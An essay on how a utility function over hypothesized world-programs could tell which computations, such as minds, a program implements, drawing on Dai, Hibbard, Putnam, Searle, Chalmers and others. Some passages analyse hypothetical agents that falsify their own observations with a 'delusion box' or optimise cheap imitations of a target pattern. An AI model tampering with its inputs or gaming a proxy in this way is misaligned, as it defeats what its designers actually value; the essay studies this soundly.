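# When does a hypothesized world-program contain the things we value?

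## Utility functions over world-programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. In the standard account, the agent has probabilities for the ways the world might be and a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Textbook problems describe outcomes in everyday words such as "the patient recovers", so nobody has to ask how the utility function detects a patient.

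Some theories represent each complete hypothesis about what the world is and how it unfolds as a computer program, called a world-program, and the agent has preferences about how the program runs. Running it produces an execution history, the full sequence of the program's internal states. These states are patterns of bits with no labels such as "person" or "pain", so the agent needs a rule that determines from any execution history whether it contains people and how they fare.

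### Dai's proposal

The idea comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong that set out what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, S, and to a bit string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output string Y. The question is what difference it makes whether S returns Y or some other string Z.

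The immediate difference is mathematical. Any program that calls S as a subroutine on input X receives Y and carries on from there. A program that never calls S may be affected too, if it calls a different routine S′ that always gives the same output as S. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S inside it, so that choosing an output helps to settle how the universe runs. The design has four steps:

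1. The designer gives S a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, which are the programs the agent cares about.
2. The designer also gives S a utility function U over vectors ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1, E2 is one of P2, and so on down the list.
3. On receiving X, the agent takes each possible output Y in turn and forms a probability distribution over these vectors, on the supposition that S returns Y. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings the post leaves open, since no agent can deduce every consequence of a program.
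4. The agent returns the output Y* with the highest expected utility.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the last two steps in exact notation. Write E for a whole vector of histories and M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each X and Y these probabilities sum to 1, and the agent maximises

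EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E.

McAllister also describes a revision by Dai in which the agent chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The revision changes M but not U, so any difficulties with U remain.

Putting utility on vectors of histories, rather than on single histories, lets an agent's preferences about one world depend on what happens in another. For example, an agent may want P1 and P2 to contain equally many happy lives, which no weighted sum of a score for E1 and a score for E2 can express. Dai notes that when preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, the vector form reduces to the familiar combination of a probability distribution over programs and a utility function on the execution of each.

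A common choice for that distribution is the universal prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. A program q of length |q| bits gets weight 2^−|q|, so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs must come from a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. The weight of a bit string is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, a closely related quantity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record prints it.

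Dai's worked examples are easy to evaluate because each program contains a variable that the utility function can read. In the first, a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a predictor named Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a few lines of Python in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing after heads and, if Omega predicts well, $10,100 after tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, so S should pay. The utility function gets these amounts from a variable called "AI_balance". Dai's second example, about drawing balls from an urn, has a variable called "score".

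Dai recognized that a program for the physics of our universe would have no variable called "people". If someone faithfully translated our preferences about the physical world into preferences about a program, the agent's choice would serve both, but "this faithful translation is a second major open problem", the first being how to reason under logical uncertainty. The post makes this problem harder by recommending, as the default setting, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Under that setting, the agent needs preferences over every kind of mathematical object, including ones that resemble no physics anyone has proposed.

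### Why observations are not enough

Defining utility on the agent's observations avoids the translation, and is easy because the designer knows the input format in advance, but it can lead the agent to falsify what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains this using the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau introduced. The box is a function that sits between the world and the agent's senses and rewrites the observations in any way the agent likes. Consider an agent that maximises an observed reward between 0 and 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p, since a working box delivers the full reward of 1. Not using it gives at most rp + (1 − p). With r = 0.8 and p = 0.9, these values are 0.9 and 0.82. The agent can also bring p as close to 1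 as it likes by exploring, so it chooses the box regardless of what is happening outside.

Hibbard's remedy comes from an everyday case. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight and silent, yet Hibbard believes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. The judgement concerns a mental model, which observations helped to build, and a deluding device would only spoil the model. An artificial agent can work in the same two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations, by choosing the program q that best combines a high prior weight with a high probability of producing h. Then it computes utility from the model:

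u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

Here z is a history of q's internal states, so it is an execution history in Dai's sense. Suppose all that matters is whether the dogs are happy at one moment, and a true-or-false variable s in the model records this. The sum then has two terms, one for each value of s, each weighted by the probability of that value.

The designer still has to identify which variable in the model is s, but cannot know the model's variables when writing the utility function, because the agent has yet to learn q. Hibbard proposes that the designer supply specifications, such as text descriptions, images or recordings of a person, which the agent later matches to structures in whatever model it has learned. He acknowledges that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, and that the method cannot work in arbitrary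 environments. The method also leaves open what happens when the agent's ontology changes, that is, when a new model describes the world in different basic things and variables. The two-step method does deal with the delusion box, but it does so by making the agent care about the insides of a program, which is also the source of Dai's translation problem. Dai's agent has the harder task, because it must be able to interpret every program on its list, while Hibbard's needs to interpret only the single most probable model.

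A later LessWrong post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), starts from the same difficulty, that it seems hard to detect humans "(or even paperclips)" in the history of an arbitrary physics program. It proposes specifying a pattern instead of looking for objects. The agent is given a bit string that describes the shape of a paperclip and tries to make that string as probable as possible under the universal prior. The agent can influence this probability because the prior ranges over all programs, including those that contain the agent. A reader objected that the quantum state of a memory chip holding the string looks nothing like the string. Another replied that a fairly short program converts the state into the string. A third doubted this, suspecting that instructions for finding and reading the memory could be longer than a description of the universe and the string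 combined. They disagree about how much a translation can do before it is creating the pattern rather than finding it.

### Value as a sum over computations

One way to organise the problem is to separate the question of what is good from the question of what a program contains. Suppose that what matters about a world is which computations go on in it, where a person's experience over some stretch of time would be one such computation. Then, as a first attempt,

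value of P = Σ V(c) · m(c, P), summed over all computations c.

V(c) is how good or bad computation c is. The other factor, m(c, P), is whether, or how fully, P implements c. It is 0 if P doesn't implement c at all, 1 if P implements it fully, and perhaps something in between if P implements it partly.

The formula rearranges one from an essay by Brian Tomasik on the site Reducing Suffering. Tomasik considers every possible interpretation of a physical system, assigns a value to the computation the system runs under each one, and adds up these values, weighted by how plausible each interpretation is. Adding the weights of all the interpretations that yield the same computation c gives m(c, P). Tomasik regards the weights as an ethical choice because he thinks no physical fact determines which computation a system is running. Others hold that there is such a fact. On either view, an agent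 cannot act until m is specified.

People who agree completely about V can disagree about whether a world is worth having if they disagree about m. Tomasik's illustrative scores give a minute of drowning −50 and an especially joyful moment +100. Suppose a world-program fully implements the drowning, but the joyful moment appears only under a strained interpretation. If the strained interpretation counts in full, the world is worth +50. If it counts to degree 0.4, the world is worth −10, and an agent that could choose between this world and an empty one should choose the empty one. The rival theories differ mainly over m, and some deny that utility should be a sum over computations.

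Philosophers have already studied m for physical systems such as rocks and laptops. A concrete process implements an abstract computation when it carries the computation out, and an implementation criterion is a proposed rule for deciding which computations a given process implements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) begins with the simplest criterion, which it traces to Hilary Putnam. Under this criterion, a system implements a computation if there is some mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states such that, whenever the system goes from one physical state to the next, the corresponding computational states follow one another as the computation requires.

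A decoding is a mapping that reads the states of a process as the states of some computation. Vanessa Kosoy uses the word this way in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, where agents with roughly human preferences care about anything that has a low-complexity decoding into innate human concepts. A world-program specifies exactly what its states are and how they change, which removes the old difficulty of identifying the states of a process. We still have to say which decodings of those states count.

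### The parity machine

A mind is too large to work through by hand, so a much smaller computation, the parity machine, will stand in for it. The machine has two states, A and B. It switches state on input 1 and stays in the same state on input 0. If it starts in A, it is in B exactly when it has read an odd number of 1s. Suppose that running this machine is what it takes for someone to exist, and that V gives the run a large value, positive or negative.

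Now suppose that a world-program contains a switch that flips whenever a pulse arrives. Decode "up" as A, "down" as B and a pulse as input 1, and the switch is a parity machine on almost anyone's view. Suppose that another world-program contains only a clock that counts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Here are both, with the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Step | Input | Parity machine | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A | 0 |
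| 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | B | 4 |

If we decode the clock readings 0 and 3 as A, and 1, 2 and 4 as B, the clock passes through A, B, B, A, B, exactly as the parity machine does. Most people will feel this is a cheat, because the clock takes no input and whoever wrote the decoding had to work out the machine's run beforehand. But the simple mapping criterion counts the clock as implementing the machine, at least if it requires only a match along the actual run. The encyclopedia's own example is a rock warming in the sun, whose successive temperatures someone can read as the alternating output of a logic gate. Putnam and John Searle took the point further, arguing that every physical system implements every computation.

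A second device could store the running total of 1s and report whether it is odd. A third could look up the answer in a table that lists every input sequence up to some length. For sequences up to that length, both are observationally equivalent to the switch, meaning that they give the same outputs, whatever happens inside. It is harder to say whether there is someone in all three devices.

### Six tests

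A criterion that suits ordinary talk about computers can be useless in a utility function, because Dai's agent applies it to strange programs, then acts on the results and searches for whatever scores highest. This suggests six tests for a criterion.

1. The criterion applies to any program. The agent does not know which program is the real world, and it cannot wait to find out before it has preferences. Hibbard's specifications fail here by design.

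2. It excludes most computations. If every program implemented every computation to the same degree, m(c, P) would not depend on P, every world would have the same value, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any output to any other.

3. It gives defensible verdicts on programs that differ only inside. The switch, the running total and the lookup table are one such set. Tomasik offers another: take a program that is conscious by hypothesis, run it on a fixed input, and then delete every branch that the run never enters. The deleted code did nothing. A criterion that looks at counterfactuals, meaning what the process would have done had its state or input been different, may still treat the two runs differently, and its defenders owe a reason why.

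4. It can count suffering as bad. Giving V negative values looks like enough, but a formal scheme may restrict which utility functions it accepts. If the scheme requires that running more computations never makes a world worse, then no world can be worse than an empty one, and the agent cannot prefer nothing at all to a world of torment.

5. It does not reward cheap imitations when an agent optimizes for it. An agent told to raise the probability of the paperclip string would, according to the 2011 post, "pave over our world" so that it looked like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. It need not make a single working paperclip. In the same way, if a printed strip reading A, B, B, A, B counts as a parity machine and V is positive, an agent will print strips, since they cost less than switches. A criterion may sort existing cases well and still fail this test, because the agent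 goes looking for the cases that nobody thought of.

6. Someone can evaluate it, or at least approximate it. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so a criterion built on it needs a workable substitute, and the substitute has to pass the other five tests as well.

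## The view that implementation depends on the observer

The parity machine and the clock that counts from 0 to 4 have almost nothing in common, but one decoding makes their histories match. Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from decodings like this one. The first is that nearly every process implements nearly every computation. The second is that a process implements a computation only relative to someone who chooses how to read it. The second could be true even if the first is false.

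### Putnam's rock

Putnam published the best-known triviality argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out in detail before rejecting it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its maximal state at any moment is its complete physical condition. Putnam argues that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep disturbing it. The construction then has four steps:

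1. Divide the seven minutes into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Let s1 be the set of maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no maximal state recurs, the sets do not overlap.
3. Choose a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many unstructured states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example takes no input and alternates between A and B, so over seven intervals it must go through ABABABA.
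4. Define physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Read a as A and b as B.

Under this reading, the rock goes through the states ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton without input, because we can work out its sequence of states first and then group the minutes to match.

The argument can't be rejected on the grounds that the states a and b change their meaning over time, because each is a fixed set of physical conditions, and the times only help to pick out its members. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule out a and b, and prefers to object that the rock would have behaved differently in slightly different surroundings. Part of that objection does not apply to a world-program, which has no surroundings and whose own rules fix what it does next.

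Putnam's automaton is what the parity machine becomes when every input is 1. Varied inputs look harder to match. In the run A, B, B, A, B, state B leads once to B and once to A, so the state alone does not determine what comes next. But the inputs in a world-program are patterns of bits too, and a decoding can read them off the clock along with the states:

| Clock reading | Decoded state | Decoded next input | Next state under the machine's rules |
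|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | B |
| 1 | B | 0 | B |
| 2 | B | 1 | A |
| 3 | A | 1 | B |
| 4 | B | none | none |

Every row obeys the parity machine's rules. There are sixteen possible sequences of four inputs, and the same clock matches the machine's run on each of them under a different decoding.

### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture that first appeared in 1990, Searle (2002) claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same form as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle does not construct the pattern, but Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, notes that Jack Copeland later supplied a proof.

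Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states. His deeper point, which does not depend on the wall, is that 0 and 1 are not physical features in the way that mass is. We define a carburettor by the physical effect it produces, so nobody proposes making one out of pigeons. But anything can serve as a computer if someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s, which is why writers on computation describe computers made of pigeons, cats or water pipes.

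*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses an example from Spencer and colleagues, a single electronic gate, to argue that a circuit's function always depends on a mapping. The gate outputs +5 volts only when both of its inputs are at +5 volts. It computes AND if +5 volts means "true" and OR if +5 volts means "false". The parity switch is ambiguous in a similar way. It tracks whether the number of 1s is odd if a pulse counts as 1 and no pulse as 0, and whether the number of 0s is odd if the labels are reversed. Both readings stay correct whatever the inputs, so a requirement about counterfactuals would not rule out either.

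How much this matters depends on whether labels can affect experience. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) concedes that labels are relative to an observer, but defends a kind of computational structure that doesn't depend on one. However we label the switch, it has two positions, and one of its two inputs moves it between them. If experience depends only on this kind of structure, swapping the labels doesn't change who exists or how they fare.

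### One run, many minds

Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, makes Putnam's claim easier to defend by applying it only to the trace of one run, the sequence of states that a particular machine passes through on a particular input. Bishop borrows an example from Alan Turing, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless a brake stops it. A diagram of its possible behaviour branches at every position, but once we know that the brake stays off, only one path remains. Likewise, a robot whose sensor data we know can go through only one sequence of states. If the robot has experiences purely because of its computational states, then a counting machine that goes through matching states has them too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for experience.

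An obvious reply is that the robot would have reacted to different sensor data, while the counter would have gone on counting. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) identifies a tension here, since computation depends on what could have happened, but experience presumably depends only on what does happen. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, looking at something red, and deletes its unused branches step by step, as in Tomasik's example, until it becomes R2, which can only go through one fixed sequence. If R2 has no experience, then R1's experience of red either faded along the way or vanished at a single deletion, and in both cases it depended on code that never ran. Chalmers objected in discussion that R2 no longer responds to its input. Bishop answers with a robot whose image store has jammed on red. It doesn't respond to colours either, but its program is intact and reads the same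 data as it would if the robot were seeing red, so the robot should have the same experience.

The deletions make a good case against requiring counterfactuals, but they do not show that the counter implements the computation. If we trim the parity switch so that it can only go through A, B, B, A, B, it is still in the same physical position, "down", at steps 1, 2 and 4. The counter shows three different readings at those steps, and only the decoding groups them together. One could therefore accept that the trimmed switch implements the computation and deny that the counter does. Bishop accepts the counter too, because he agrees with Searle that reading certain counter states as B is no more a matter of convention than reading +5 volts as "true".

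*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica 2023) gives an argument that preserves the counterfactuals. Consider a program that stores its input throughout the run and contains a clock that never returns to an earlier value. Runs on different inputs then never merge, so we can re-encode the bits to make two runs trade places, and every step will still follow the program's rules. With n bits of input there are 2ⁿ runs, and at least (2ⁿ − 2)! re-encodings turn one chosen run into another. Suppose the program is a mind that has a happy day on one input and a miserable day on another. By Stoica's reasoning, the bits that encode the happy day also encode the miserable one.

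Stoica demonstrates this with a working program. Two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program checks only the division in which one friend takes everything, and records a difference of 60 cents. A re-encoding then converts this record into the result for any other division. If the other friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the difference becomes 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so that division is fair. Stoica concludes that the program computed all the divisions at once, in encrypted form.

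But the subtraction happens in the re-encoding. Stoica grants that the re-encoding is equivalent to undoing the first calculation and doing the second, and that extracting all 2ⁿ answers would take time proportional to 2ⁿ. These concessions suggest that the decoder is doing the computing. They don't settle the matter, because every decoding does some work, even the one that reads +5 volts as "true", and nobody in this dispute has said how much work a decoder can do before the computation counts as its own.

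Stoica argues that either one brain has many contradictory minds or minds are not computations, and chooses the second. If minds were computations, Stoica reasons, most re-encoded minds would be wildly inconsistent, so people who find their own minds fairly consistent would have to be extraordinarily lucky. This argument depends on giving every re-encoding equal weight, and someone who believes minds are computations can reject that weighting.

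Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, trace the ambiguity to physics. Suppose a system passes through eight states. If we read the states alternately as 1 and 0, the system produces 10101010. If we read the first four as 1 and the rest as 0, it produces 11110000. Their multiple-computations theorem, which is more modest than Putnam's claim, is that some fairly simple systems implement more than one computation at once, even under stricter criteria than the simple mapping. They explain this by saying that a system's exact physical state belongs to infinitely many groups, such as all the states with the same volume or the same energy distribution, and that these groups are equally real. A computation requires someone to pick out certain groups and label them.

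Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings don't single out one of its computations. A laptop's user seems to single out word processing, because the user sees the pixels on the screen and not the gravitational pull of the battery. They reply that the user is also a physical system, with many properties that interact with many properties of the laptop. A second observer brought in to choose among these would raise the same problem. Hemmo and Shenker stop the regress with the identity theory of mind, on which a certain physical property of the brain is identical to the mental state.

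### What happens to the utility function

If Putnam's conclusion holds for world-programs, the simple mapping fails the test of excluding most computations. Every world then has the same total value, K, so all of the agent's outputs tie. If there are infinitely many computations with positive and negative values, the total may be undefined.

Worlds would still differ in one respect, because a process can match a run only if it has enough distinct states. A clock with five readings matches sixteen four-step runs of the parity machine, and a clock with six readings matches thirty-two five-step runs. If V gives every full-length run the same positive value, one more tick doubles the value of the world. An agent with this utility function would neglect everything else to keep a counter running.

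The essay on Reducing Suffering gives an example of the same problem. Three copies of a person exist as software, one in a blue room and two in a red room, and they must bet on the colour of their room without seeing it. If the person cares only about these three copies, red is the better bet, because two of them will win. But if the person also counts copies that someone could read into the molecules of the walls, some copies win whichever way they bet, and the choice hardly matters.

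An unrestricted mapping is therefore useless in a utility function. It could still be the correct account of implementation, since the facts need not be convenient for an agent.

### Rejecting computation, or accepting ascription

Putnam proposed in 1967 that mental states are functional states, which depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. By 1988 he thought that organisms have "too many" functional organisations for a mind to be any one of them. Limiting the argument to objects with the right inputs and outputs did not change his view, because we could then read the required inner states into whatever connects the inputs to the outputs, and having a mind would just be behaving in a certain way. Searle also denies that a mind is a program. If they are right, Dai's agent is looking for the wrong thing when it sums over computations, and it needs to look for some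 other property.

The identity theory supplies one, but it restricts which things can have minds. Hemmo and Shenker hold that a mental state cannot occur in different physical kinds, so a world-program with unfamiliar physics might contain nobody, even if its inhabitants talked and behaved exactly like us. The theory also doesn't avoid decodings altogether. Tomasik points out that if C-fibres (the nerve fibres in philosophers' stock example of pain) are anything with the right structure, one can mentally carve them out of any chunk of matter. To exclude such carvings, the theory must require the right elements in the right places, which rules out still more possible minds.

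Searle's position also needs adjusting when the world is itself a program. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner defends a recent version of it, arguing that only an experiencing agent can divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. A world-program's states are already divided, so at least one computation, the program itself, is present without any observer. But people would be patterns at a much higher level, and how to read those patterns would still depend on an observer. That observer cannot be someone inside the program, because the agent evaluating the hypothesis would first have to detect them, so it must be the agent itself or whoever wrote its utility function.

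Schweizer accepts that we ascribe computations to things, and does not see this as a threat. Under some mapping, a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind implements. This would give the bucket a mind only if implementing the right program were sufficient for having one, which Schweizer denies. Schweizer thinks a science of the mind should start with creatures that talk and plan, then look for a mapping that follows the causal path from their inputs to their outputs. In the same way, a computational model of a cola machine is about real coins and real cans. Several mappings may meet this requirement, and Schweizer thinks none of them is the true one.

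This is a reasonable way to do science, but it is hard to apply to Dai's agent. A scientist already knows which objects talk and which are coins. The agent has an execution history in which nothing is labeled, so identifying the objects that talk is the problem it started with.

### Minds and tables

Tomasik defends his view that attributing welfare is an ethical choice by comparing minds with tables. Some things are more naturally tables than others, and those are the things we call tables. We would not conclude that being a table cannot be a matter of structure just because one could mentally carve a table shape out of any large block of matter. Tomasik thinks the same is true of algorithms and minds.

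The comparison counts against concluding from silly readings that computational accounts fail. An uncut block contains a table shape, but that doesn't show that structure is irrelevant to being a table. Likewise, a strained reading of a clock doesn't show that computation is irrelevant to having a mind.

We can also say what is wrong with the silly readings. An uncut table won't hold a plate, and for minds Tomasik's corresponding test is prediction. If a model of a dog's brain indicates thirst, we can predict that the dog will go to its water bowl. Reading the same thirsty dog into a wall doesn't help us predict where the wall's molecules will move. The clock's decoding doesn't help us predict either, because it covers only readings 0 to 4, whereas the switch's decoding covers every future pulse. These differences are objective, however much weight we decide to give them.

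The comparison with tables is less convincing when applied to value. Tables exist for our purposes, and if something serves those purposes, there is no further question about whether it is a table. A dog's thirst seems to matter to the dog, whether or not anyone finds it useful to call the dog thirsty. Tomasik replies that this impression comes from believing in a property beyond physics, and that no such property exists. He may be right, but then the comparison depends on that claim and cannot be evidence for it. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the dog suffers can accept everything Tomasik says about tables and algorithms and still reject his conclusion about suffering.

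The two cases also differ in practice. People mostly agree about tables because they have grown up with similar furniture and use it in similar ways. Dai's agent has to judge programs that nobody is used to judging, so "more naturally" needs a definition before it can guide those judgements.

### A fact to discover or a choice to make

Two people can assign the same value to a world and still act differently if one thinks implementation is a matter of fact and the other thinks it is a matter of choice. In the earlier example, a world contains a drowning, valued at −50, and a joyful moment, valued at +100, which is there only under a strained interpretation. The first person thinks there is a fact about whether the joyful moment is real, and gives it a 40% chance. The second thinks there is no such fact, and decides to count the moment at 40% of its value. Both value the world at −10 and prefer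 an empty world, valued at 0.

Suppose an inquiry could settle the matter before they choose. The first person has a 40% chance of learning that the world is worth +50 and choosing it, and a 60% chance of learning that it is worth −50 and choosing the empty world. The expected result is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20, so the inquiry is worth up to 20 units. The inquiry is worth nothing to the second person unless they expect further reflection to change their mind.

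Someone who believes there is a fact about what a system implements should therefore build uncertainty into the utility function, by including several criteria for implementation, each with a probability that the agent can revise. It is difficult to say what evidence would change these probabilities. We already know everything about how the switch and the clock work and still disagree, so further experiments on them would not help. The agent would have to rely on arguments such as Bishop's deletions to revise the probabilities.

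The triviality thesis should presumably get some probability too. If it has a 10% chance of being true and would give every available world the same total K, it adds 0.1K to every option and cannot affect the choice. But if each extra tick of a clock doubles the total, its contribution does not cancel out, and even a small probability of the thesis could determine what the agent does.

Someone who thinks the criterion is a matter of choice can leave out the triviality thesis, because a rule that values all worlds alike cannot help them choose between worlds. They can draft a criterion, try it on cases such as the trimmed robot and the jammed image store, and revise it when they cannot accept the result. If two people still disagree, they disagree about values and may have to compromise. On this view, the agent cannot discover the right criterion by studying the world, so someone has to write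 the criterion down or tell the agent whose judgement to follow.

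## The view that causal organization decides

If there is a fact about what a process implements, something about the switch makes it a parity machine, and the clock lacks it. One difference is that the switch responds to pulses, while the clock would have counted 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 whatever pulses arrived. Chalmers builds his account of implementation on this difference. He holds that a process implements a computation when the causal relations among its states mirror the formal relations among the computation's states, including relations that play no part in the actual run. He needed several attempts to define this, because the early versions admit devices that plainly shouldn't count.

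### Clocks, dials and input memories

Putnam's rock goes from state a to state b every time in its seven minutes, but Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional, meaning that the system must go on to b however it comes to be in a. The rock fails this test because slightly different radiation in the second minute might have pushed it into some other state. Putnam's construction also assigns no physical states to the automaton states that the run never visits. If the automaton has a rule taking one such state, C, to another, D, a real implementation needs a physical state that corresponds to C and would lead to one that corresponds to D.

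Adding a clock and a dial to the system repairs both faults. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of readings, and the dial stays at whatever setting it has. Suppose that the automaton's rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. With the dial at 1, successive clock readings count as A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they count as C, D, C, D and so on. Even if the dial stays at 1 for the whole run, the system would have gone from C to D if the dial had been at 2. The same construction works for every automaton without input, provided that the clock never runs out of readings, so any system with such a clock and a dial implements all of them.

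Chalmers attributes this result to the automata, which have no input. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states, and a wind-up toy could do the same, as perhaps could a videotape of someone's life. He writes that "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way."

Once the automaton takes input, the strong conditional has to hold for every pair of state and input, and the clock doesn't meet this condition. Suppose pulses reach the clock from outside. When the clock reads 1, which we decoded as B, an input of 0 should lead to B and an input of 1 should lead to A. But the clock goes to 2 whichever input it receives, and 2 can't decode as both A and B. A dial doesn't help, because the pulses don't affect it either.

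But a strip of paper that lists every pulse passes the test. We can decode any list with an even number of 1s as A and any list with an odd number as B. If the strip reads 10, it is in B. Adding a 0 gives 100, which is still B, while adding a 1 instead gives 101, which is A. This works for every list and every pulse, because each sequence of pulses leaves a distinct record. The strip therefore implements the parity machine, although nothing in it ever flips and somebody has to count the 1s to tell which state it is in.

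Chalmers calls such a record an input memory and proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that shares its input-output dependencies. The dial supplies any states that no sequence of inputs would reach. If minds were automata of this kind, two people who each carried a video camera and a dial and behaved alike in all circumstances would have to be mentally alike.

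### Machines with parts

His remedy is to stop treating the state of a mind as one unstructured item. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list [S1, S2, …, Sn] of separately variable parts. For each part, a rule gives its next value, which may depend on the whole current list and on the input. A system implements such an automaton under these conditions:

- The system's internal state divides into parts s1, s2, …, sn, each in its own region of the system.
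- A mapping takes the possible values of each part to values of the corresponding item in the list. Similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
- For every transition in the automaton's rules, if the system were in a matching combination of values and received a matching input, this would cause it to enter a matching next combination and give a matching output.

The last condition covers combinations of values that would never occur in normal running. If we set one part to the value it had on Monday and another part to the value it had on Tuesday, the system must still continue correctly.

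The parity machine has only one part, so this definition does not exclude the paper strip. It does exclude paper strips as an implementation of a machine that counts 1s from 0 to 3 and then starts again. This machine has a ones bit, which flips whenever a 1 arrives, and a twos bit, which flips when a 1 arrives while the ones bit is 1. We could try to implement it with two paper strips, one for each bit, each listing every pulse. The ones bit is 1 if its strip has an odd number of 1s. The twos bit is 1 if the number of 1s on its strip leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4.

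This works as long as the strips have the same list. But if a twos strip that reads 1 is next to a blank ones strip, both bits decode as 0, so the twos bit should stay at 0 when a 1 arrives. Instead, its strip then reads 11, which decodes as 1. The error occurs because the change to the twos strip does not depend on what was on the ones strip.

The strips could pass if each copied the other at every step, but then they would at least double in length each time. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, each part would be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps. With n parts, the system grows by a factor of n at every step, so a false implementation of anything like a brain would become larger than the universe in a fraction of a second.

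He admits that these systems satisfy his definition but thinks they shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but doesn't develop either idea. He is content to leave the problem unsolved for now because no physically realistic system grows in this way. The problem is more pressing for Dai's agent, because a world-program need not obey our physics, and a program whose memory triples at every step can be very short.

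### Are the parts really separate?

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, shows that each combinatorial-state automaton is an ordinary finite-state automaton in a different notation. We can pack any list of whole numbers into a single number by using them as powers of primes. For example, [1, 0, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5² = 50, and factorising 50 gives the list back. The earlier results therefore apply to combinatorial-state automata too, unless the items in the list correspond to independent parts of the system.

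Sprevak agrees that they should, but argues that distinct regions of space are the wrong test. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different parts of a computation through the same place. Some early computers stored many numbers as pulses travelling through one tube of mercury. A modern computer moves data around its memory and uses pointers to keep track of it. Chalmers had already noticed the problem with pointers, and suggests that such a computer strictly implements a more complicated automaton, related in some purely mathematical way to the one we are interested in.

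Sprevak also argues that the test lets in too much. By Putnam's construction, each of several bordering regions of a rock implements any automaton. We can read whatever crosses the borders as signals between the regions, so together they implement any automaton with that many parts. Sprevak says that it is not hard to make this result hold counterfactually, but he does not show how, and the paper strips suggest that it is hard. A region that would respond correctly to every combination of its neighbours' states has to distinguish those combinations, which is the requirement that made the strips grow, so the rock is a weaker objection to the test than his examples of radio signals and pointers.

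He considers the independence condition incomplete until someone explains what independence is, and he prefers to explain it through what the parts represent. That might work for brains and laptops, but Dai's agent would then have to find out what patterns of unlabelled bits represent, which is no easier than finding out what they implement.

Sprevak also objects on grounds of generality. A Turing machine keeps its control mechanism separate from its tape, and the translation into one long list of parts erases this distinction. If a mind's value under V depends partly on how the mind works, the translation could lose something that matters.

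Matthias Scheutz offers a different criticism. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), he argues that no account that simply matches physical states with computational states can overcome Putnam's result. *Do Walls Compute After All?* extends Putnam's construction to automata with input by treating conditions at a system's boundary as the input. Scheutz doubts that we can require a system to support counterfactuals, since even a good PC malfunctions in a strong magnetic field. He also thinks his labelling satisfies this requirement vacuously, because it covers only one input string.

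Chalmers answers the point about the magnet by allowing the conditionals to set aside extraordinary circumstances. In reply to the other point, he insists that a labelling that doesn't cover most of an automaton's states leaves out most of the automaton.

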